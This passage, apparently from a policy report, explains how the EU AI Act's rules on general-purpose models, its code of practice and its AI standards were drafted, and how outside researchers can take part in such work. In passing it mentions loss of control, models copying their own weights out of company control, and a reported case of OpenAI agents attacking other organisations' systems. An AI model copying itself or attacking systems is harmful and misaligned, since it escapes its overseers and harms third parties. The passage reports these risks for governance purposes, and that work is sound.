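OpenAI told EU officials in a 2022 paper that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. Google and Microsoft also wanted the duties to fall mainly on the companies that used a model for risky purposes. The Council's exemption for developers who rule out such uses fits that position, though governments had their own reasons for wanting light rules.

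### Parliament's version

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published a brief backed by more than 50 academics and organisations, many of them American. They urged the EU to regulate general-purpose AI throughout its development and not to let developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. Parliament adopted its position in June, leaving out the Council's exemption for developers who used such disclaimers. Members of Parliament had been working on the issue for months, so the brief probably strengthened a position some of them already held.

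*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024), a white paper, describes Parliament's text as the only draft with detailed rules on foundation models, as general-purpose models were often called at the time. The text would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, involve independent experts in evaluation, and aim for suitable levels of "corrigibility". Safety researchers use this term, which was dropped in the trilogue, for how readily a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Legislators rarely use it, so it probably came from someone who had read that research or talked to the people who write it.

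Some academics wrote openly for the negotiators. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) asks how much risk a company may leave in place in a high-risk system. It favours a test of reasonableness, such as the one in Parliament's amendments, and says it accepts the danger of "shooting at a moving target" for the chance to influence the trilogue. Parliament's text said the remaining risk must be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final Act says only "judged to be acceptable", although the paper came out before the trilogue discussed the clause and defended wording already in one of the two competing texts.

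### A late objection and the December agreement

In September 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy in Brussels, published a plan for regulating general-purpose models in tiers, with the heaviest duties for the most capable. The following month Spain, which was chairing the Council, proposed a tiered approach to the negotiators. The match in timing and content is good evidence that outside work was useful. But Spanish officials did not say where they got the idea, and some of the largest AI developers were also calling for special rules on the most capable models.

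Then in November the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a "non-paper", an unofficial statement of their position. They opposed legal duties based on "un-tested norms" for foundation models. They proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct, together with "model cards", short documents describing what a model can do and how its developer tested it.

European developers had been lobbying for something like this. Mistral, a French start-up with a former French digital minister among its advisers, argued publicly that the EU should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Germany's Aleph Alpha had the same commercial interest. These governments hoped that Mistral and Aleph Alpha would give Europe its own AI industry, so an American safety researcher had little to offer them in comparison.

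The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes it as adding a track for general-purpose AI alongside the older risk categories. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have further duties. A model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains that the law presumes a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it.

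A common rule of thumb estimates the training compute *C* from the number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D*, which are the word fragments in the training data:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Companies can argue that a model above the threshold is not dangerous, and the European Commission can designate one below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a much lower figure, 10^23, as a guide to which models count as general-purpose.

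In July 2023, before the EU agreed on a compute threshold, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, and many co-authors discussed one of 10^26 operations in a paper on regulating frontier models. Several of the co-authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the idea did not come only from critics of the industry. President Biden used the same figure in an executive order that October. The EU's threshold was ten times lower and so covered more models. No public document explains how the negotiators chose it.

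Parliament and the researchers who supported it kept binding duties in the statute, and the three governments appear to have got codes of practice, which neither the Council nor Parliament had proposed before the trilogue. So the code that later gave foreign safety researchers their best position in any AI rule-making process seems to have started as part of an attempt to avoid binding rules on models.

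Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the duties for systemic-risk models in Article 55. A company must evaluate its model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Companies must notify the Commission while still developing the model, which is earlier than most Chinese rules apply. It is less clear whether the duties cover a model that never reaches the European market, since the Act generally exempts research and development before release.

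The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give examples of systemic risks, including help with weapons, models that copy themselves, and control problems that arise when a model fails to match human intent. Recitals create no duties, but drafters can cite them as evidence of what the legislature meant.

### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The Act states the duties for systemic-risk models in a few short paragraphs and leaves the detail to other documents. Formal technical standards would have taken too long, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, so the legislature added a code of practice that the Commission's new AI Office could produce in nine months.

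The AI Act gave outside experts no right to take part in drafting the code. Under Recital 116, the AI Office "could, where appropriate," consult civil society and other experts, and it chose to let them run the drafting. On 30 July 2024 the European Commission invited developers, companies that build on their models, non-profits, copyright holders, academics and independent experts to apply by 25 August, a deadline that a researcher away for the month could have missed. The AI Office received 427 responses to a written consultation that closed on 18 September, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September. The Commission says it invited public bodies from around the world that work on AI risk to attend as observers.

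The AI Office divided the work among four groups and appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs. It chose them from the applicants for their expertise and independence from companies, and also considered gender and geography.

| Group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
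| 3. Technical ways to reduce systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Bengio and Rajkumar were from Canada and Bommasani was from the United States. Several others were Europeans working outside the EU, including Anderljung and Ziosi in Britain and Schaake and Reuel at Stanford University in California. Counting by nationality therefore understates how well foreign institutions were represented.

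Most of the 13 had published research on AI or its regulation before they applied. Anderljung had co-written the 2023 paper on frontier models, and Bengio was leading the *International AI Safety Report*. Scientists' reputations also helped them reach senior Chinese officials, but in Brussels their reputations led to a formal role in writing the code of practice.

### Three drafts in four months

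The chairs published three drafts for comment in just under four months.

| Text | Published | Comments due | Time allowed | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days | 36 pages |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, over Christmas | 66 pages |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days | Four documents, with 61 pages on safety and security |
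| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | None | Three chapters |

Registered participants gave feedback through a survey. In the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs invited written feedback from working group members and plenary observers, but only encouraged other readers to visit a website explaining the text. Anyone who had not registered in the summer of 2024 was therefore in a weaker position throughout.

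The chairs had promised to finish by 2 May 2025, as the Act required, but were more than two months late. They continued to receive written and oral feedback after the third draft but did not publish a fourth for comment, so anyone who wanted to object to the final wording would have had to guess what it would be.

### External evaluation survived

Supporters of outside testing feared that a company assessing its own model would have an incentive to test it lightly and interpret the results favourably. Parliament's 2023 text addressed this concern by requiring independent experts, but the final Act dropped this requirement. Article 55 requires evaluation without specifying who must do it, and a recital mentions both internal and independent external testing. The chairs could cite the recital for support, but the Act did not require them to make outside testing compulsory.

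The first two drafts called for independent expert assessment but left companies considerable room to decide when they needed it. The chairs made assessment the default in the third draft. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a company had to obtain an independent external assessment unless the model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". It also had to help outside researchers examine the model after release.

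Industry groups objected to outside assessment on the grounds that the Act did not require it. Companies also worried about leaks of confidential information and about delays to new models, particularly since few organisations were qualified to do the tests. The shortage of testers was a real problem because an evaluator without the skill or computing power to bring out a model's full capabilities may report that the model is safe simply because it performed poorly in the test.

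The final code kept the requirement for external evaluation but changed the exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite a real effort, such as a public call open for 20 business days. After release, companies must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, and must not sue them for good-faith testing.

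This is the better of the two provisions for judging the chairs' influence, because large companies opposed it, the statute did not require it, and it became firmer between the first draft and the final text. The published drafts do not show which chair argued for it, though the minutes of the drafting meetings might.

### The list of risks shrank

The code also had to say which risks every signatory must assess, and the chairs changed this list several times.

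| Text | Risks that every signatory must assess |
|---|---|
| First draft | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination |
| Third draft | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
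| Final code | The same four, and any others found through a required search |

Discrimination moved to a list of risks that companies might consider. The legal argument for moving it was that the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can also discriminate on a large scale. The AI Office had already pointed to this definition in a box it added to the second draft, where it suggested that its own guidance might be a better place for some of the draft's discussion of systemic risk.

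Civil-society groups and several politicians who had negotiated the Act protested. They pointed out that the definition covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and they thought companies would ignore a voluntary list. Developers generally wanted a short list because each extra item meant more testing.

The final text is a compromise that requires signatories to assess the four named risks and also search for others, including risks to fundamental rights, public health and society. Discrimination can therefore still be assessed if a signatory finds that it meets the legal definition. The chairs also moved automated AI research from the list of separate risks to the capabilities that could cause other risks. That change attracted less attention, though a model that can improve itself or its successors could make loss of control more likely.

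The list turned out well for safety researchers. Loss of control and help with weapons stayed on it in every draft, although the second draft described loss of control less directly. Human rights groups lost ground, even though they had more participants and a stronger tradition of work in Brussels. Two plausible reasons are that the definition favoured dangers specific to the most advanced models and that several chairs had worked on those dangers for years.

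### Companies had better access too

Developers could attend special workshops with the chairs before each draft, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the process in April 2025. They concluded that the companies had "structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The two groups named Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, among others (CADE, *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*).

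The separate workshops are documented, and the groups also found some of the lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Another paper, the *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". It said "members of civil society" led the drafting groups, although most of the chairs were academics.

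The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the code. Two months later, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few American companies privileged access as drafting was ending. Oueslati worked for The Future Society, which had its own goals for the text. But the complaint identified a real problem, since other participants could not respond to changes they hadn't seen.

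Industry thought the process was unfair to companies. Project DISCO, a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, said the drafting had gone "off track" early on. Companies got a shorter list of risks and more flexible wording, but they failed to remove external evaluation, and the Commission refused to postpone the rules on general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* still finds that industry shaped the code "to a significant extent" and that the code leaves developers considerable discretion.

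### Why a chair counts for more than a commenter

Commenters could suggest clauses, but the chairs decided whether to include them. The chairs read the submissions, met with companies, national officials and members of Parliament, and wrote the next draft. If a company said that a test was impossible, the chairs could ask why and find wording that met the objection. Commenters usually learned what had happened to their suggestions when the next draft came out.

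The drafters also had more influence than commenters because the same 13 people worked on the text from autumn 2024 to July 2025. They could restore a clause that others had weakened or trade one point for another. Commenters had to start again with each draft, and they competed with hundreds of others for the chairs' attention. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the code as developed by 13 independent experts "with input from over 1,000 stakeholders".

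But the chairs had limited freedom to write their own views into the code. The Act limited which risks counted as systemic and what the code could ask for. The AI Office organised the meetings and could add its own notes to the drafts. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to approve the final code. If the code had failed, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

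Companies had a different kind of veto, because a code that no large developer would sign would have failed, however sound its clauses. The chairs therefore had to weigh strict requirements against the risk of losing a signatory, which may explain some of the exceptions in the final text. The separate groups also had little time to coordinate, and by the third draft their sections differed so much in style that the final code is effectively three documents.

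### What signatories promised

EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reported that the Commission and the AI Board had approved the code in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had committed to signing by the end of July, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, which the Commission allowed. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, although the Act applies to Chinese models placed on the European market.

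The safety chapter has ten commitments. A signatory writes a safety framework, much like the frontier safety policies some developers already had, and says in advance how much risk it would consider unacceptable. It tests each new model for the named risks, adds safeguards, and gives the AI Office a report on the model before its EU release. It must not release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

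Signatories must also send a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights, the numbers that determine how it works, to a place outside the company's control. China's 2025 practice guide on AI emergencies has no category for such copying.

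Signing the code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act, though it doesn't prove compliance. For companies that sign, the Commission concentrates on whether they have kept their commitments. Companies that don't sign can expect more questions. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, as the European Commission's *Article 101* provides.

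### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission lists loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons among the dangers that the most advanced developers must now address. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, under the timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

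The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, explains how. Evaluators can ask for a model's source code and weights, and for every level of access the company gives its own staff. The Commission can require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. If the danger is urgent and the company appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

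The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as the 24th, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives the 29th. In one set of requests, the Office asked advanced developers about safety, security, the monitoring of models after release, and external evaluation, which the chairs had kept in the code over industry objections. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

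In September a journalist asked the Commission about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations' systems. Spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

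The Commission has wide powers but a small staff. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Developers know their own models better and can pay evaluators more. In November three non-profits, including The Future Society, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the strictest duties still depend heavily on what developers declare about themselves. Researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works in California, joined them.

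Outsiders have few ways to start a case. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company that builds products on another developer's model can complain about that developer through a separate channel, and people who work with a developer can report it anonymously. A foreign researcher with evidence of a breach would do better to take it to the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model.

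The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who also co-led the report for the Chinese regulator's World Internet Conference. The Commission's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Both scientists work at British universities and advise on enforcing the law, though Britain left the EU in 2020 and had no vote on it.

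The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf, either from the panel or through an open call. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers during at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, because organisations that know how to test frontier models have often learned by working for the companies that make them.

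## Taking part in technical standards committees

Private organisations write technical standards, and national standards bodies supply most of the experts, so the European Commission can't choose the drafters as it did for the code of practice. A researcher who wants to help write a standard usually has to start with their own country's standards body.

Two committees do most of the general standards work on AI. SC 42 (in full, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) writes international standards for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). JTC 21 writes European standards for CEN and CENELEC, two organisations that the EU officially recognises. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge counted 82 AI standards published or in progress at SC 42 in November 2025 and 40 at JTC 21. JTC 21 planned 31 of its 40 as harmonised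 standards for the AI Act.

The Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and law enforcement. The request does not include the systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models, which the code of practice covers. A safety researcher on JTC 21 can work on human oversight, robustness or cybersecurity, but the committee is probably the wrong place to propose a test for self-replication in a frontier model.

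### Getting a seat

National standards bodies run "mirror" committees that follow the work of SC 42 and JTC 21. Britain's national body is the British Standards Institution (BSI), and the American one is ANSI. A researcher applies to join the mirror committee, which decides the country's comments and votes. The committee can also nominate the researcher to a working group, where experts write the text. Votes are cast by country, so the researcher has to persuade the rest of the mirror committee before trying to persuade anyone abroad.

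Each country has one vote in SC 42, whatever its size. The Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, and some said that big technology companies use this rule to their advantage by placing staff on several national committees at once.

Whether a researcher from outside the EU can join JTC 21 depends on their country. BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC although Britain has left the EU, and Norway, Iceland and Switzerland take part through their own national bodies. Researchers in the United States or China have no national delegation and would need to take part through a liaison organisation or an employer with a European office. Since 2022, EU law has also allowed only national standards bodies to make decisions on standards that the Commission requests. The Commission wanted this because some multinationals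 had collected more votes than the bodies representing everyone else, particularly at ETSI, the third European standards organisation.

A liaison organisation can send experts and comment on drafts but can't vote. Roberts and Ziosi name two with links to the ISO and IEC committees on AI: MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. A committee's national members decide on each application, and some ISO and IEC committees have turned down three European associations, which represent environmental groups, trade unions and small firms. Those three and the consumer association ANEC may join any CEN or CENELEC committee by right. A safety think tank has no such right, so it should look for support among the national members before it applies.

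ETSI is easier to enter because companies, universities and non-profits can join it directly. It had 56 AI standards published or in progress, mostly on telecoms and cybersecurity. As far as Hennessy and Mügge could tell, none was due to become a harmonised standard for the AI Act.

A seat on a standards committee lets a researcher read early drafts, propose wording and answer objections in meetings. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies taking part, so a researcher can't post a draft online for colleagues to criticise. Outside the official minutes, members may not reveal who said something unless that person agrees. Members also assign the rights in text they contribute, though they can usually keep using it themselves.

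### From proposal to publication

Both committees take a standard through similar stages. The periods below are the usual ones.

| Stage | SC 42 | JTC 21 | Room for technical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New work item | 12-week ballot | Committee adopts the project, often after a Commission request | Scope and purpose are open |
| Working draft | Experts write the text in a working group | The same | Greatest |
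| Committee draft | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Comments within the committee | Considerable |
| Public draft | 12-week ballot with comments | 12-week enquiry with a vote and comments | Limited |
| Final vote | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | Editorial corrections only |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | CEN and CENELEC publish it, and the Commission assesses harmonised standards | None until a revision |

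At SC 42, a new project needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and at least five must promise to supply experts. A safety researcher with an idea for a standard therefore needs allies in several countries before drafting can begin. ISO projects are meant to take 18, 24 or 36 months.

Technical changes are difficult to make after the public draft. National bodies can still attach technical comments to their votes, but the working group has already settled most arguments and is reluctant to reopen them. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. In the final vote, countries can only accept or reject the text. Committees normally review a standard within five years and can start sooner.

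A harmonised standard also has to satisfy the European Commission, which issued its request for AI standards in 2023 and replaced it in 2025. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

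After a standard is published, the Commission checks that it reflects the law. The presumption of compliance applies only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A clause that the committee has agreed on can therefore still cause problems later. The Commission's checklist covers, for example, whether other people could reproduce a test and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. Member states and the European Parliament can object even after citation.

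### Who takes part, and what it costs

SC 42 had 51 participating countries and 26 observers in November 2025, and its members included China, Russia and the United States. JTC 21 had more than 1,000 experts, the most of any CEN-CENELEC technical committee.

It is much harder to find out whom those experts work for. JTC 21's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The committee's inclusiveness group sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the European Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, says that large technology companies are overrepresented. The Commission's reply doesn't give the response rate or a separate share for each group, so readers can't tell from the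 questionnaire whether that is true.

Counting committee members would not show how much time each can spend on standards. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees compared experts whom Big Tech pays to work on standards 80 hours a week with civil-society experts who struggle to find five hours. Others said that small companies and poorer countries were underrepresented, and that delegates from poorer countries often abstained. Some of the companies that know most about advanced AI were also missing. OpenAI, for example, was largely absent, perhaps because its products work well without international standards.

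In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders can at least follow the timetable with a free online tool, built by a contributor to the British AI Standards Hub, that shows the status and target date of each draft.

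Committee membership mainly requires time. One interviewee in the Oxford study thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. At five hours a week, that is nearly 400 hours. BSI does not charge committee members, but some national bodies do, and experts or their employers usually pay for travel. EU grants give a rough idea of what a permanent presence costs an organisation. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, although these grants fund work on all kinds of standards.

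A researcher who can't spare that much time can comment through an intermediary. The AI Standards Hub and NIST, the American government's standards agency, have run pilots that collect comments from a wider group and pass them to the committees. NIST also works with outside contributors on "zero drafts", early texts that a committee can use as a starting point. Contributors can suggest wording for these drafts before committee members have a text to defend. Some civil-society experts told Roberts and Ziosi that only full membership brings real influence, which may be true for contested clauses.

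### A consumer group's contribution

The clearest public example of a non-industry group contributing to an AI Act standard is ANEC, a consumer association rather than an AI safety organisation. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), they contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability.

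EN 18286 sets out how providers of high-risk AI should organise their quality management, including their documentation and their control of a system throughout its life. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies that follow it are now presumed to meet Article 17 of the AI Act, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains.

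ANEC's work therefore went into a text with legal effect, but the public account doesn't identify any sentence that ANEC wrote or changed. Drafts and minutes are confidential, so it is hard for anyone else to find one. Nobody seems to have traced a clause in a JTC 21 or SC 42 standard to an AI safety organisation, and an organisation that had written one might struggle to prove it.

### Whether formal committees should standardise the frontier

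Roberts and Ziosi argue that bodies such as ISO should leave the newest problems to others. They interviewed users of standards and people at rival organisations as well as standards writers, because people inside ISO have an interest in ISO doing more. Their case study was fairness in large language models, which researchers have studied for years.

Even there, interviewees saw serious difficulties. Researchers had developed ways to measure bias in systems that sort people into categories, such as a tool that selects job applicants, but these methods don't transfer easily to a model that writes text for thousands of purposes. Countries also disagree about what is fair. An American rule of thumb treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. One interviewee said it would be illegal in Britain to use a system that followed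 a standard based on this rule.

Companies have little reason to adopt the standards voluntarily, and committees take years to agree. Attempts to include more people have slowed some discussions further, because newcomers reopened questions that the group had almost settled. ISO has faster procedures that let an outside organisation submit a finished specification for approval, but these involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for a company to get its own preferences adopted.

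Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the work. ISO and similar bodies would write standards on "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is already established, such as how a company should organise its risk management. Industry groups and government AI safety institutes would write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications, including tests for new models, and could change them quickly. For example, a formal standard might require a company to evaluate its model for dangerous abilities, while a separate specification would say which tests to run this year.

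Their case study applies only partly to safety standards. Disagreement over values may matter less for loss of control than for fairness, since few governments want AI systems that people can't stop. But the science is less settled, and if a committee wrote a detailed test into a standard today, companies could still be using it long after better tests existed. A requirement to keep an agent's activity logs, or to have a working shutdown procedure, would stay useful for longer.

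*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), an earlier proposal, gives the institutes a larger role. It argues that they have technical staff, government backing and the ability to bring national experts together. Unlike ISO and IEC, they also don't depend on selling standards. The proposal compares three groups of countries that could work on standards through the institutes.

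| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

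Both papers recommend that the institutes supply technical knowledge, but the 2024 proposal would also let the signatories of the Seoul Declaration set standards among themselves. This would be quicker but would exclude China. Roberts and Ziosi found that links between the institutes and the formal committees still appeared weak.

In August 2024 the proposal listed institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada, and counted the EU's AI Office as a similar body. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The new American name emphasises standards, but the new mission makes it less likely that the United States and the EU will agree on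 joint safety thresholds. China now has a counterpart, CnAISDA, which would have to rely on its member institutes for technical work.

### The European delays

CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the AI Act standards in April 2025. They missed that deadline and another in August, according to a European Parliament research note reported by the Cypriot newspaper Politis. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, blamed the complexity of the work, the need for agreement in a large and varied committee, and requirements in the Act that no international standard covered.

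The Commission had considered using an existing international standard for quality management, ISO/IEC 42001, but decided that it treated risk too differently from the Act. ISO's management standards generally define risk by its effect on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 therefore had to write EN 18286.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to finish standards sooner. Small groups would complete the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the public enquiry would skip the final vote. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. The handling of comments matters more to outsiders, because if a standard skips the final vote, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update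 on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The public can still comment on such a standard, but their comments won't change the version that companies will use first.

The EU then postponed the duties themselves, partly because the standards were late, according to Recital 2 of *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026). The rules for uses such as hiring and law enforcement will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. By late October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard in place.

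Even with the extra time, a researcher who joined a mirror committee in December 2026 and needed 18 months to learn the process would not be ready until mid-2028, after the first high-risk duties had begun. JTC 21 will have fixed the scope of the current drafts long before then. The second editions are a better target, because JTC 21 intends to start preparing them as soon as it publishes the first ones. A researcher who already has evidence that a requirement fails in practice could give that evidence to a current committee member now.

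The procedure may become more open. In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules intended to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Standards bodies would have stronger duties to include academics and civil society. The Commission could also make wider use of specifications written elsewhere, which might give a safety institute's tests a way into European law. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal.

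### How international standards become national ones

CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC that let them adopt an international standard with or without changes. About 20 of SC 42's projects overlap with JTC 21's plans for harmonised standards. A researcher who improves one of these standards at SC 42 may therefore also influence European practice, although the Commission's decision on ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an international standard can fail at the last step. World Trade Organization rules also push governments to base technical regulations on international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate.

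China adopts international standards too, and its Standardization Law encourages this where they suit national conditions. In 2024 China issued ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that the Commission rejected for Article 17, as a recommended national standard, GB/T 45081. A foreigner without an organisation in China can't join TC260 but can work through SC 42 on a text that China may later adopt. However, the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42 is separate from TC260, which can write its own safety requirements.

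Chinese experts are also active in writing the international standards. According to Xinhua, the market regulator claims to have led 78 international AI standards, including 29 general ones on subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator did not publish a list with the claim or explain what counts as leading a standard, which could mean proposing it, editing it or chairing the group. The total must include work outside SC 42, since 15 technical bodies contributed to the 49 standards for particular uses.

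The regulator also says that China and several other countries have drafted a guideline on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with corrupted data. It calls the draft the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. If the proposal goes through ISO and IEC, foreign experts can comment on it through their own national bodies, and their Chinese colleagues will have to respond to the comments.

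## When to send input, and how to tell whether it changed the text

Advice to contribute early to a foreign rule assumes that people know which contributions worked, but often nobody knows. If the final text changes as a researcher's comment suggested, the researcher might tell a funder that the comment succeeded. But the ministry may have had other reasons for the change, or may have made it before the comment arrived.

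### Tracing a clause to its source

The easiest way to check whether a submission changed the text is to compare the draft, the submission and the final version, looking for wording that appears in the last two but not the first. Unusual wording is better evidence than common wording. Thousands of laws contain "appropriate measures", but a newly coined term such as Tencent's "deep synthesis" has few possible sources.

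Software can compare many texts at once. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in the two together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

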